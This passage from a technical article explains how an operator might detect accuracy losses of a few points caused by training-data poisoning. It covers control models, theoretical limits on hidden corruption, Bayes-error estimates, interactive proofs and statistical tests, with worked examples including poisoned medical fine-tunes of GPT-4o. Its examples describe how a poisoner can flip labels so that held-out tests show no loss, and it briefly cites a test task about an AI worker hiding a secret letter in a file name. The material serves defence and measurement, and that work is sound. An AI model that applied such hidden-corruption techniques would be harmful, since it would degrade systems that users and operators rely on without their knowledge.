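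A human baseline also takes a lot of work to establish properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and the testing conditions, such as the resources people could use. Any of these can change the human score by more than the few-point loss an operator is trying to detect. If a human baseline is impractical, the standard allows other reference points, including the scores of earlier models.

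Fixed rules, such as a list of phrases that mark an email as spam, take little computing power to run once written. They don't learn from new data, so poisoned data cannot change them. If the rules outperform the model, something has gone badly wrong. But a good model is normally much more accurate than simple rules, and will keep most of that lead after losing three points of accuracy. The rules are more useful as a check on the inputs, because a fall in their accuracy means the cases have changed.

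Alber and colleagues developed a more elaborate fixed check, which compares medical statements in a model's answers with a database of established biomedical relationships. NYU Langone reports that the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. Because it examines individual answers, it can find false statements without an estimate of the model's unpoisoned accuracy. However, it can check only the kinds of facts in its database, and the 91.9% figure does not measure how often it flags correct statements.

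### A control model trained on trusted data

A control model is a second model that the operator trains only for comparison. The operator trains it with the same procedure as the deployed model, but on data from a source the poisoner could not reach. This makes it the closest substitute for the unpoisoned model, and even a new service can train one. The operator has to pay for the trusted data and the extra training, and needs labelled cases to test both models on.

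A small trusted dataset can be easy to collect, but training a competitive model from scratch takes far more data. *FLTrust* (2020) describes a defence for federated learning in which the server holds a small clean dataset and uses it to judge the updates that clients send. It suggests that a provider could have its employees produce and label the data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which tests the same defence on images, the provider kept 1,000 pictures from an earlier stage of training on clean data, 100 for each of ten classes.

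Lack of data is the main weakness of a control model. Suppose the unpoisoned accuracy is 85%, and a control model trained on the smaller trusted dataset would reach only 81%. The deployed model's lead over the control is then the four points that the control loses for lack of data, minus whatever the deployed model has lost to poisoning:

lead = loss from having less data − loss from poisoning

| Loss from poisoning | Deployed model | Control model | Lead of the deployed model |
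|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 81.0% | +4.0 |
| 1.5 | 83.5% | 81.0% | +2.5 |
| 3 | 82.0% | 81.0% | +1.0 |
| 4 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 0 |
| 6 | 79.0% | 81.0% | −2.0 |

With a three-point loss, the poisoned model is still one point ahead of the control model. An operator who investigated only when the control model scored higher would miss every loss below four points. To catch a loss of 1.5 points, the operator would have to investigate as soon as the lead fell to 2.5 points. That threshold depends on knowing that the normal lead is four points, which has to be estimated separately. If the normal lead could be anywhere from three to five points, a lead of 2.5 could mean a loss of anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 points.

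One way to reduce the problem is to train a third model on a random sample of the ordinary training data, as large as the trusted dataset. Both small models then have equally little training data. If the one trained on trusted data reaches 81% accuracy and the other 78%, something about the ordinary data lowers accuracy by about three points at that scale. The loss may be somewhat different in the model trained on the full dataset, because the effect of poison can change with the amount of data.

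The two datasets must also be similar in other respects. Employees who know they are producing training data may write more neatly than the service's users. A trusted model trained on their writing would then score lower on real inputs, which would hide some of the accuracy loss from poisoning.

The trusted data may also be poisoned. *FLTrust* notes that this could happen to its clean dataset if the data came from the internet or an insider tampered with it. Operators also cannot easily pick clean examples out of a suspect dataset. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that, on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, neither existing automated methods nor human inspection was precise enough, and people missed many of the poisoned images. A control model trained on data that still contained poison would lose some accuracy too, making the deployed model's loss look smaller.

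When the operator suspects a particular source, a better control is a model trained on everything except that source. Leaving out a supplier of 5% of the data should reduce accuracy much less than training on only a small trusted dataset, so the loss from having less data is less likely to mask the harm done by the supplier's data. If accuracy rises without the supplier, its data were harmful, though the supplier may not have intended harm.

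*FedGraM* (2025) describes a version of this method for federated learning called RONI, short for "reject on negative impact". For each client, the server combines the updates with and without that client's and tests both models on validation data. It then discards the updates that raise the error rate most. This requires no retraining, but a round with 50 clients produces 50 extra models to test, and the server often lacks the labelled data it needs. For a model trained in one place, each suspect source requires another training run.

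Leaving out one source at a time works badly when the poison comes from many sources. If 34 of 34,000 clients are compromised, removing one leaves the other 33, and the change in accuracy will usually be too small to measure. The operator could instead leave out whole groups, such as all the clients that joined in a particular month, but this would help only if most of the compromised clients were in the same group.

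## Estimating the accuracy the model would have reached

An operator who wants to avoid the expense of training a control model cannot calculate the unpoisoned accuracy from the suspect data alone, because an honest source and a poisoned one can supply exactly the same data. Several methods give a partial answer if the operator also has some trusted labels, which are correct answers from a channel the poisoner cannot influence. These methods usually give only an upper limit on the loss, but in a few favourable cases they are precise enough to detect a loss of one to three points.

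### Two worlds with identical data

Suppose a spam filter learns from messages labelled 0 (wanted) or 1 (spam). Messages from one online shop make up 3% of the data, and all are labelled 0. Those labels could be true because the shop's customers want the messages, or the messages could be spam whose labels a poisoner has changed from 1 to 0.

The training data are the same in both worlds, so the same procedure produces the same model, or each possible model with the same probability if training involves chance. Suppose the filter learns to let the shop's messages through and classifies 95% of all messages correctly if the labels are true. If the poisoner changed the labels, the filter is wrong about all of the shop's messages and its accuracy is 92%. With correct labels, its accuracy would have been 95%, assuming they were just as easy to learn.

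| | Labels are true | Poisoner changed the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out cases from the same channel | 95% | 95% |
| Actual accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Unpoisoned accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy loss | 0 | 3 points |

The poisoner also changed the labels of the held-out cases, so the filter's wrong answers match those labels and the test shows no loss of accuracy. Collecting ten times as much data through the same channel or using a better algorithm would not help, because anything the operator computes from these data would be the same if the labels were correct.

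The operator can tell the worlds apart once the trusted labels include some of the shop's messages. If someone reliable relabels 100 randomly chosen messages, the chance that none of them comes from the shop is about 5%. The new label on each of the shop's messages will contradict the old one. One contradiction could be an honest mistake, but three or four from the same sender would be hard to explain that way. Common sense can also serve as a trusted label, for instance if an engineer reads the messages and sees that nobody could want them.

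This example requires the poisoner to control every label in the subgroup. A poisoner who controlled only some of them would leave a mixture of 0s and 1s. That mixture might look suspicious, but a classical result in learning theory shows that mixed labels can also make two worlds look identical.

### How much harm corrupted data can hide

The result comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which uses a theory called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In PAC learning, a learner receives random examples and must, with high probability, find a rule whose error rate is below a target ε. In the malicious version, each example has probability η of going to an adversary, who can replace it with anything. The adversary knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

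Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if

η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

The proof requires only that, roughly, two of the candidate rules agree on some inputs and disagree on others. The limit holds for any amount of data and computing. It implies that if a share η of the examples is corrupt, the lowest error rate anyone can guarantee is η / (1 − η), which is 3.09% for η = 3%.

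Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short version of the proof. Imagine only two kinds of input, a common one and a rare one that makes up a share ε of real cases. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one. Whenever the adversary gets to replace an example, it supplies the rare input with the wrong label. The learner then sees:

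- the common input, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε)
- the rare input with the right label, with probability (1 − η)ε
- the rare input with the wrong label, with probability η

The last two are equal when η = ε / (1 + ε). For ε = 3%, η is 2.91%, and 10,000 examples would contain about 291 rare inputs with each label. The data look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess lowers accuracy by three percentage points.

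The adversary in this proof cannot choose which examples it replaces. Diochnos classes that as noise and reserves the word "poisoning" for attackers who pick their targets within a fixed budget. Blanc (2026) explains in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that an attacker with that choice can hide twice as much error. If the shop's messages made up 6% of the data, the poisoner could change half of their labels, which is 3% of all labels. The shop's messages would then be evenly split between the two labels in both worlds, and a filter that always treats them the same way would be wrong about all 6% in one of those worlds. In general, the best guarantee against such an attacker is an error rate of 2η.

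Blanc's new result is that models can do better by answering at random where the labels conflict. A filter that blocked half of the shop's messages at random would be wrong about 3% of all messages in either world. This explains why sources give two versions of the limit. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives 2ε / (1 + 2ε), which matches Blanc's figure for models that may answer at random. The limit is ε / (1 + ε) for models that always give the same answer to the same input.

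An operator can't use these formulas to work out how much accuracy a particular model has lost, because they describe the worst case for an ideal learner. Such a learner starts with a set of rules that includes the true one and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Real training can do worse. For η = 5%, the formulas give error rates of 5.3% and 10%, but in the experiments described earlier, a poisoning budget of 5% lowered logistic regression's accuracy on spam emails by 26 points.

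Real losses can also be much smaller. Diochnos shows that if labels flip at random, learning is still possible when almost half of them are wrong, because random flips make every rule look worse without changing which looks best. That may be why plain label flipping lowered a neural network's accuracy on handwritten digits by only 0.05 points.

### Extrapolating from smaller training runs

Models usually improve with more data in a fairly regular way, so developers train on small samples and forecast how accurate the full model will be. A common formula for the error rate with n training examples is

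error(n) = a + b × n^(−c)

The constant *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the other two constants describe how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as data is added. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 2020 study in which Henighan and colleagues separated these two parts of the error for Transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

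In this invented example, each fourfold increase in data adds half as much accuracy as the one before:

| Training examples | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 64% | |
| 10,000 | 76% | 12 |
| 40,000 | 82% | 6 |
| 160,000 (forecast) | 85% | 3 |

If the full model reached only 82%, the operator would have a reason to investigate. But this comparison works only if the small samples are clean. Random samples of poisoned data contain about the same share of poison as the whole, so extrapolating the curve gives the poisoned accuracy, and the full model seems to perform as expected. In the spam example, each run would get the same score on held-out cases whether or not the labels were true.

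An operator who trusts the data collected before a certain date can fit the curve to that older data and test all the models on trusted labels. Even then, a one-point error in the last run, the one with 40,000 examples, shifts the forecast by about two points, which is as large as many of the losses the operator is looking for. If that run had by chance scored 81% instead of 82%, the forecast would fall to 83.1%, and at 83% it would rise to 87.1%. Training several models at each size and averaging their results would reduce this error.

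The forecast is much better when most of the data are trusted. If 130,000 of the 160,000 examples are older and clean, the same curve predicts that the other 30,000 should add only about 0.3 points, and an error of half that amount would shift the forecast by only 0.15 points. An operator who trained on the older data and got 84.7% could expect about 85% from the full set, so a result of 83% would suggest a loss of about two points. The model trained on the older data serves as a control, with a small correction for its smaller training set. This comparison can reveal losses of one to three points if the test set is large enough, though the newer data may also lower accuracy for reasons other than poisoning.

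### Estimating the best possible accuracy

Another approach is to estimate the highest accuracy that any model could reach. A good estimate would show whether the provider in the handwriting example was right to accept 80% as the limit. Researchers usually express this limit as the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any model could reach with the available inputs.

The best possible accuracy depends on how much information the inputs contain. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes error exactly. In one task, a model reads an audit memo and judges whether an AI worker hid a secret letter in a file name. The best possible accuracy is 98.1% if the memo gives the letter, 92.6% if it narrows the letter to a range of four, and 85.5% if it narrows it to a range of eight.

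On real tasks nobody knows the exact probabilities, but people can estimate them. Ishida and colleagues use soft labels, which give the probability that a case belongs to class 1 instead of a plain yes or no. If that probability is 0.8, the best answer is 1, and it will be wrong 20% of the time. The estimate of the Bayes error is simply the average of these unavoidable errors:

estimated Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p) over all cases

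For four cases with probabilities of 1.00, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, the unavoidable errors are 0, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, which average 18.75%. The method requires neither a model nor the inputs. If the soft labels are exact, Ishida and colleagues' formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 2.1 percentage points of the true value for 1,000 cases, and within 0.7 points for 10,000.

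Exact soft labels are rarely available, so researchers usually ask many people to label each case and use the share who choose class 1 instead. With few people, this makes the task look easier than it is. Three people can't split evenly on a case where both classes are equally likely, so they will appear to agree more than they should. With one person per case, the estimated Bayes error is always zero.

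The original theory allowed this bias to be as large as 55.7 points on a two-class version of CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs each labelled by about 50 people. That bound was too loose to show that the estimate was useful. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the bias in this case is at most 0.28 points.

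Differences in how people label images cause more trouble. On four two-class versions of CIFAR-10, Ishida and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer, a modern image model, made fewer errors than their estimated minimum, which should be impossible. The original labellers had searched for images of each class and then removed mistakes. The CIFAR-10H volunteers saw only the shrunken images and disagreed more often. When the researchers tested the model against the volunteers' labels, its error rate equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum. An operator therefore needs to use the same labelling process for the soft labels and the test labels.

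Ushio and colleagues also studied soft labels that are systematically biased, such as those from overcautious doctors. They corrected these with one ordinary label per case, assuming only that the soft labels rank the cases in the right order. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the worst correction method they tried scored nearly 38 times worse than the best on a measure of how well the estimates track known changes in the Bayes error.

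Estimates from ordinary labels alone are less reliable. One family of methods checks whether similar cases have different labels, which would suggest that the task is uncertain. Dai and colleagues found that two such methods often overestimated the Bayes error even with 4,000 cases. The estimated ranges frequently lay entirely above the true value, especially for the easiest versions of the tasks. Even 4,000 cases can be too few for a case's nearest neighbour to be very similar, so the neighbour's different label may be correct. An operator who trusted such an estimate might conclude that a disappointing model was already as good as it could be.

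Researchers can't check these estimates directly on real data, because the true Bayes error is unknown. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, get round this by replacing a known share ρ of the labels at random. With C classes and an original Bayes error of R, the new value should be

R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R)

A good estimator should follow this rise as ρ grows. The formula also covers a poisoner who scrambles labels in both the training and the test data. With two classes and 6% of labels replaced, a Bayes error of 5% rises to 7.7%. The best rule is still the same, so a model trained on these data may have lost almost no accuracy on real cases. But an accurate estimator would report that the best possible accuracy had fallen from 95% to 92.3%, and the operator would think the task had become harder.

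Accuracy is also a poor measure when one class is rare, because a model can miss every member of that class and still have high overall accuracy. Such a model's balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two classes, is at least 50%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the soft-label method to this measure. With exact soft labels and a known class balance, the guaranteed margin is again 0.7 points for 10,000 cases.

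They also estimate the best possible AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of class 1 above a random member of class 0. With 10,000 cases, the margin for this estimate is 3.8 points if the classes are balanced and about 12 points if the rare class makes up 2.7% of cases, as trucks did in Dahme's recordings.

### Why the best possible accuracy is not enough

An unpoisoned model can fall short of the best possible accuracy because its design is too simple, it had too little data, or people accidentally mislabelled some of its training examples. These shortfalls are often larger than the loss from poisoning. The table compares the accuracies of three unpoisoned models from the experiments described earlier with the best published accuracies that Renggli and colleagues listed in 2021.

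| Task and model | Unpoisoned accuracy | Best published accuracy | Shortfall without poison | Loss from poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, federated network | 86.6% | 99.5% | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Digits, logistic regression | 92.34% | 99.87% | 7.53 | 5.40 |
| Digits, small neural network | 98.02% | 99.87% | 1.85 | 3.99 |

Without poisoning, the federated network would be 12.9 points below the best published result, and with corrupted data it would be 14.4 points below. An operator who saw only the 14.4-point gap could not tell that poisoning caused 1.5 points of it.

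The gap between the best possible accuracy and the model's actual accuracy is still useful as an upper limit on the loss from poisoning, because the model couldn't have exceeded the best possible accuracy even without poisoning. That limit is too high to be much use to the federated network's operator, but for a very accurate model it can be low enough to rule out any loss that would matter.

For example, Ishida and colleagues grouped the Fashion-MNIST pictures into two classes and used human labels to estimate a Bayes error of 3.48%, with a margin of about 0.08 points. An ordinary network had an error rate of 3.85% on labels from the same people. If those people are trustworthy, poisoning can have lowered the network's accuracy by at most about half a point, after allowing for the uncertainty in both figures, so an operator worried about a loss of 1.5 points could stop looking.

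Some tasks don't allow this much precision. Ishida and colleagues also estimated how predictable a large machine-learning conference's (ICLR's) acceptance decisions are, using reviewers' average scores as soft labels. The estimated Bayes error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022, with margins of 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. These figures also depend on the assumption that the final decision is like a weighted coin toss, with odds set by the reviewers' scores.

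The method is also expensive, because fifty labels for each of 10,000 images come to half a million labels. Trusted people must supply them, since labels from the poisoner's channel would reproduce the problem of the two worlds. An operator who can afford that many trusted labels would normally do better to get one label for each of many more cases and measure the model's accuracy directly.

### Estimating learnability from a few examples

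A small trusted dataset is often not enough to train a good control model. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, found a way to estimate how well the best linear model would do from too little data to train it. A linear model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results.

The method compares pairs of examples. If the features predict the label, two examples with similar features will tend to have similar labels, and the strength of this tendency across all pairs shows how much of the variation in labels a linear model could explain. A hundred examples form 4,950 pairs, so even a small dataset holds a lot of this information. In the simplest setting, where the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the number of examples needed for the estimate grows with the square root of the number of features, while the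 number needed to learn the weights grows with the number of features. For 10,000 features, the estimate takes hundreds of examples and learning the weights takes tens of thousands.

That advantage applies to rough estimates. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d + n) / n, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples. With 10,000 of each, the error is about 1.4% of the variation in the labels, so an operator needs thousands of trusted examples to detect a loss of one or two points. Kong and Valiant extend the method to classification, but only for linear classifiers and under assumptions about how the data are generated.

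For a deployed linear model, the estimate could replace a control model that has too little data. It would again give an upper limit, because normal training may not find the best linear model even on clean data. A neural network can be more accurate than any linear model, so the estimate doesn't give an upper limit for a network.

### Proofs that a model is close to the best

Theorists have also looked for ways to certify that a model is nearly as good as the best one of its kind. One is testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). Many efficient learning algorithms work only if the inputs follow a particular pattern, such as a bell curve. Testable learning pairs such an algorithm with a test of whether the data are good enough for it to work. The algorithm must then either produce a good model or stop and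 report that its assumption does not hold, as *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains.

A model counts as good here if its error rate on the supplied data is within ε of the lowest that any model in its class could reach. This guarantee is useless against the poisoner in the spam example because it only measures error against the supplied data. Letting the shop's messages through is the best rule for the labels in that data, so the filter would pass the check in both worlds.

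Researchers have since designed tests for other assumptions. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) lists work on testing for changes in the inputs, for the type of noise in the labels and for label quality. Such a test might catch a poisoner who left a strange mixture of labels, but it would not flag the shop's messages, because their labels are perfectly consistent.

Interactive proofs are more promising because the person checking the model can use separate data. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed PAC verification for people who receive a model from someone they do not trust. The supplier, called the prover, has plenty of data and computing power. The recipient, called the verifier, asks the prover questions and checks the answers against a much smaller set of examples. The verifier needs only a modest test set to measure the model's own error rate. It is harder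 to establish that no other model in the class would do much better, but the prover's answers let the verifier do this with fewer examples than training a rival model would take.

This check can expose the poisoned spam filter if the verifier's examples have trusted labels. The verifier would find that blocking the shop's messages gives better results, and would reject the claim that the filter was close to the best. A filter that passed with a tolerance of one point could have lost at most one point to poisoning, because an unpoisoned filter of the same kind could not beat the best in its class. A filter that failed might have been poisoned or just poorly trained.

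Finding a proof for the models that people actually use is difficult. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) constructs proofs for certain classes of Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no values into a single yes or no. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Mutreja and Shafer extended PAC verification to more general statistical algorithms in 2022. Neither result gives the operator of a large neural network a practical way to check that the network's accuracy is within a point or two of the best network of its kind.

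## Measuring a drop of a few points with labelled examples

An operator can test for a drop in accuracy by comparing the model with a reference model, such as the previous release or a control model, on test cases with trusted labels. The number of test cases largely determines how small a drop the operator can detect.

### The chance error in one accuracy figure

If a model's real accuracy is p, each randomly chosen test case is like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "correct" with probability p. One toss has a variance of p(1 − p). Over n independent tosses the variances add up to np(1 − p), and dividing the number of correct answers by n divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured accuracy:

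standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's real accuracy is 85% and it is tested on 1,000 labelled examples, the standard error is 1.13 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the real value, which here means between 82.8% and 87.2%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty emails from one sender are not, because a model that misreads one will probably misread the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The standard error was 0.44 points by the simple formula, but 1.34 points after allowing for questions that shared a passage. The benchmark was therefore as informative as about 1,000 independent questions.

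### Comparing two models on separate cases

When two models take tests made up of different cases, the variances of their accuracies add. The usual 5% two-sided test reports a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time if the models are equally accurate. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a drop of a given size when the drop is real. For a power of 80%, the real drop must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting the drop δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of cases gives

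n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. Detecting a fall from 85% to 82% takes about 2,400 cases for each model. A fall from 85% to 84% takes about 20,600, because a drop one third as large requires roughly nine times as many cases.

An operator who cares only about falls in accuracy can use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer cases.

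### Testing both models on the same cases

If the operator has kept a working copy of the reference model, both models can answer the same questions. This saves a lot of labelling, because only the cases that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better.

Let b be the number of cases that only the reference model gets right and c the number that only the deployed model gets right. The measured drop is (b − c) / n. If the models are equally accurate, each of these b + c cases is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a toss of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar based a test on this idea in 1947. If the models differ in correctness on a share d of all cases, the standard error of the drop is about √(d / n), and the number of cases for 80% power is

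n = 7.85 × d / δ²

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) uses the same relation to calculate the smallest drop that a given test can reliably detect. For d = 5% and a one-point drop, n is about 3,900. The models would then differ on about 195 cases, with the reference model right on perhaps 117 and the deployed model right on 78. If each model were equally likely to be right on these cases, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

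The table gives the number of cases for three sizes of drop from 85%.

| Real drop | Separate cases, for each model | Same cases, models differ on 5% | Same cases, models differ on 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,400 | 440 | 1,100 |
| 1.5 points | 9,300 | 1,700 | 4,500 |
| 1 point | 20,600 | 3,900 | 10,200 |

Disagreement of 5% is realistic for some retrained models. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random numbers used in training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% and pairs of models disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. But on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, they disagreed on 23.8%. That rate would raise the number of cases needed to detect a one-point drop to about 18,700.

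Models from different developers usually disagree on more cases than two versions of the same model do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of language models and finds that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is close to p(1 − p), the variance for a single model with accuracy p. At 85% accuracy, this means the two models disagree on about 13% of cases. Testing both on the same cases then only halves the number each must answer, compared with testing them on separate cases. Detecting a small drop therefore usually takes more labelled cases when the reference is a rival's product than when it is an earlier release.

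Paired tests can detect very small drops when the two models are nearly identical. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) looked for damage from compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.79 points less accurate across several benchmarks. That drop was within the margin of error if the two scores were treated as independent, but the paired test gave a P value of about 0.00002. They also detected drops of 0.3 points. Retraining changes a model's answers more than light compression does, so an operator looking for poison should expect to need more labelled examples than this study used.

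A language model's score also varies by chance because the model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. Kübler and colleagues note that this can happen even when the model is set to always give the most likely answer, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer processes together. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this variation. Wang calculates that two typical models' scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant with separate tests, 8 points with paired tests, and 2 to 4 points with paired tests and averaging.

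The operator has to store the result for every example, because a paired test can't be run from overall scores alone. Zhuang and colleagues compared four language models before and after compression, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They could not run the paired test they recommend because they had not kept the individual results. The largest change they found was 3.2 points. If a model's results before and after compression differed on 10% of questions, a paired test on 500 questions would reliably detect only drops of about four points or more.

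### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that the deployed model is less accurate than the reference, but not that its training data caused the loss. A random seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples, so two runs with different seeds produce models with different accuracies even when both use the same clean data. A larger test set gives a more precise measurement of the difference between two models, but doesn't identify its cause.

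This variation is much larger for some tasks than for others. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three types of image model on three datasets, 50 times for each combination. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs, which is the typical distance from the average, ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed two public collections of repeatedly trained models. In a collection of 1,000 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.36 points. The distribution was lopsided, with the worst tenth of the runs at least two points below the median and the worst run eight points below it. Someone who got one of those runs could easily suspect poisoning. The other collection contained 25 versions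 of BERT, an older language model. With the same training recipe, they varied by 0.21 points on one language task and by 6.1 points on another, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report that retraining a model with only the seed changed moved its score by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training method they had measured. Three runs of the same configuration scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They found this variation after weeks of trying to improve the model, which reasons in Greek. By then they had built five new sets of training data to fix what they took for a fault in the first.

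If σ is the standard deviation between runs, two single runs on equally good data will differ by more than 2.77σ only about 5% of the time. A smaller gap is weak evidence against the data. To detect an average difference of δ with 80% power, the operator must train this many models on each of the two datasets:

runs = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

| Model and task | Standard deviation between runs | Gap that two clean runs rarely exceed | Runs on each dataset, 3-point drop | Runs on each dataset, 1.5-point drop |
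|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's least variable, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.4 | under 5 | under 5 |
| Huang's most variable, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 1.9 | under 5 | under 5 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1.36 | 3.8 | under 5 | 13 |
| Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 12.2 | 34 | 135 |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 6.1 | 16.9 | 65 | 260 |

Where the table entry is "under 5", five runs is still a sensible minimum, because two or three runs give a very poor estimate of σ. Knopov and Shvai recommend the same minimum for a related formula. The 4.4-point figure for Greek reasoning comes from only three runs, so the last two entries in that row are rough.

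Running the control model many times gives a precise average, but the deployed model is still a single draw, so it has to be about 2σ below that average before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To attribute the drop to the data, an operator also has to retrain several times on the suspect data. This is practical for the kind of fine-tuning that took Sun and colleagues half an hour per run, but usually not for a large model trained from scratch.

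Control models trained on small trusted datasets are likely to vary more between runs. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), four runs on the full training set all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, while the standard deviation was 0.73 points with half the data and 1.59 points with a fifth. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but they suggest that an operator should measure σ at the control's dataset size instead of assuming it matches the full model's.

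Some of the variation between runs has no effect on users. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained image models on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. After the longest training, the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But when he split the test images in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The runs were almost equally good and their scores differed by luck on particular images, so in such cases a larger test set would shrink the spread. This does not hold when training is unstable or when the test cases come from a different source than the training data, as they often do for deployed models.

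Huang tried to reduce the number of runs needed by using each run's early training record to predict some of the variation in its final accuracy. This narrowed the margin of error by at most 8.8% with 50 runs per model and widened it with ten, so it cannot replace extra training runs.

### A worked example from medical fine-tuning

These calculations can be applied to the published results of Yang and colleagues, who describe their clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o as similar. Their table includes a standard error for each accuracy. MedQA has 1,273 questions, so the formula gives a standard error of 1.08 points at an accuracy of 81.93%, which matches the table. The other standard errors imply about 4,200 questions for MedMCQA and 1,000 for PubMedQA.

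The last column below divides each change by its standard error, treating the two scores as independent.

| Task and benchmark | Clean | Poisoned | Change | Standard error of change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination, MedQA | 81.93% | 78.87% | −3.06 | 1.58 | −1.9 |
| Vaccination, MedMCQA | 73.58% | 69.88% | −3.70 | 0.99 | −3.7 |
| Vaccination, PubMedQA | 64.30% | 62.30% | −2.00 | 2.16 | −0.9 |
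| Drugs, MedQA | 80.83% | 80.20% | −0.63 | 1.57 | −0.4 |
| Drugs, MedMCQA | 73.06% | 71.72% | −1.34 | 0.98 | −1.4 |
| Drugs, PubMedQA | 67.70% | 61.20% | −6.50 | 2.11 | −3.1 |
| Diagnostic tests, MedQA | 80.20% | 81.46% | +1.26 | 1.56 | +0.8 |
| Diagnostic tests, MedMCQA | 72.36% | 72.70% | +0.34 | 0.97 | +0.4 |
| Diagnostic tests, PubMedQA | 61.60% | 64.30% | +2.70 | 2.16 | +1.3 |

Two of the nine changes are clearly significant, and both are losses. Running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, but both losses exceed 2.8 standard errors, the cutoff under the strict correction of dividing the 5% threshold by nine. None of the three gains on the diagnostic-test task is significant.

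The vaccination model's accuracy loss on MedQA falls just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. It would almost certainly exceed that threshold in a paired test, which is possible because both models answered the same questions. If exactly one model was right on 15% of the questions, the loss would be 2.8 standard errors. The article gives only overall scores, so readers cannot run the paired test.

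Each row compares only one clean model with one poisoned model, so the significant results may partly reflect variation between training runs. The spread of the three clean models' scores gives a rough estimate of that variation, although the models learned different tasks. Given that spread, chance alone would produce a PubMedQA score as far from the clean average as the poisoned drug model's about 44% of the time. For the poisoned vaccination model on MedMCQA, the figure is just under 5%, which is moderate evidence that the poisoned examples lowered general medical accuracy.

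The other seven comparisons do not show that the models are equally accurate. If the scores are independent, a real drop must be about 2.8 points on MedMCQA, 4.4 on MedQA and 6.0 on PubMedQA to have an 80% chance of being detected, so an operator using these benchmarks would often miss the kind of loss they are looking for. Yang and colleagues note that they did not use a statistical method to choose their sample sizes.

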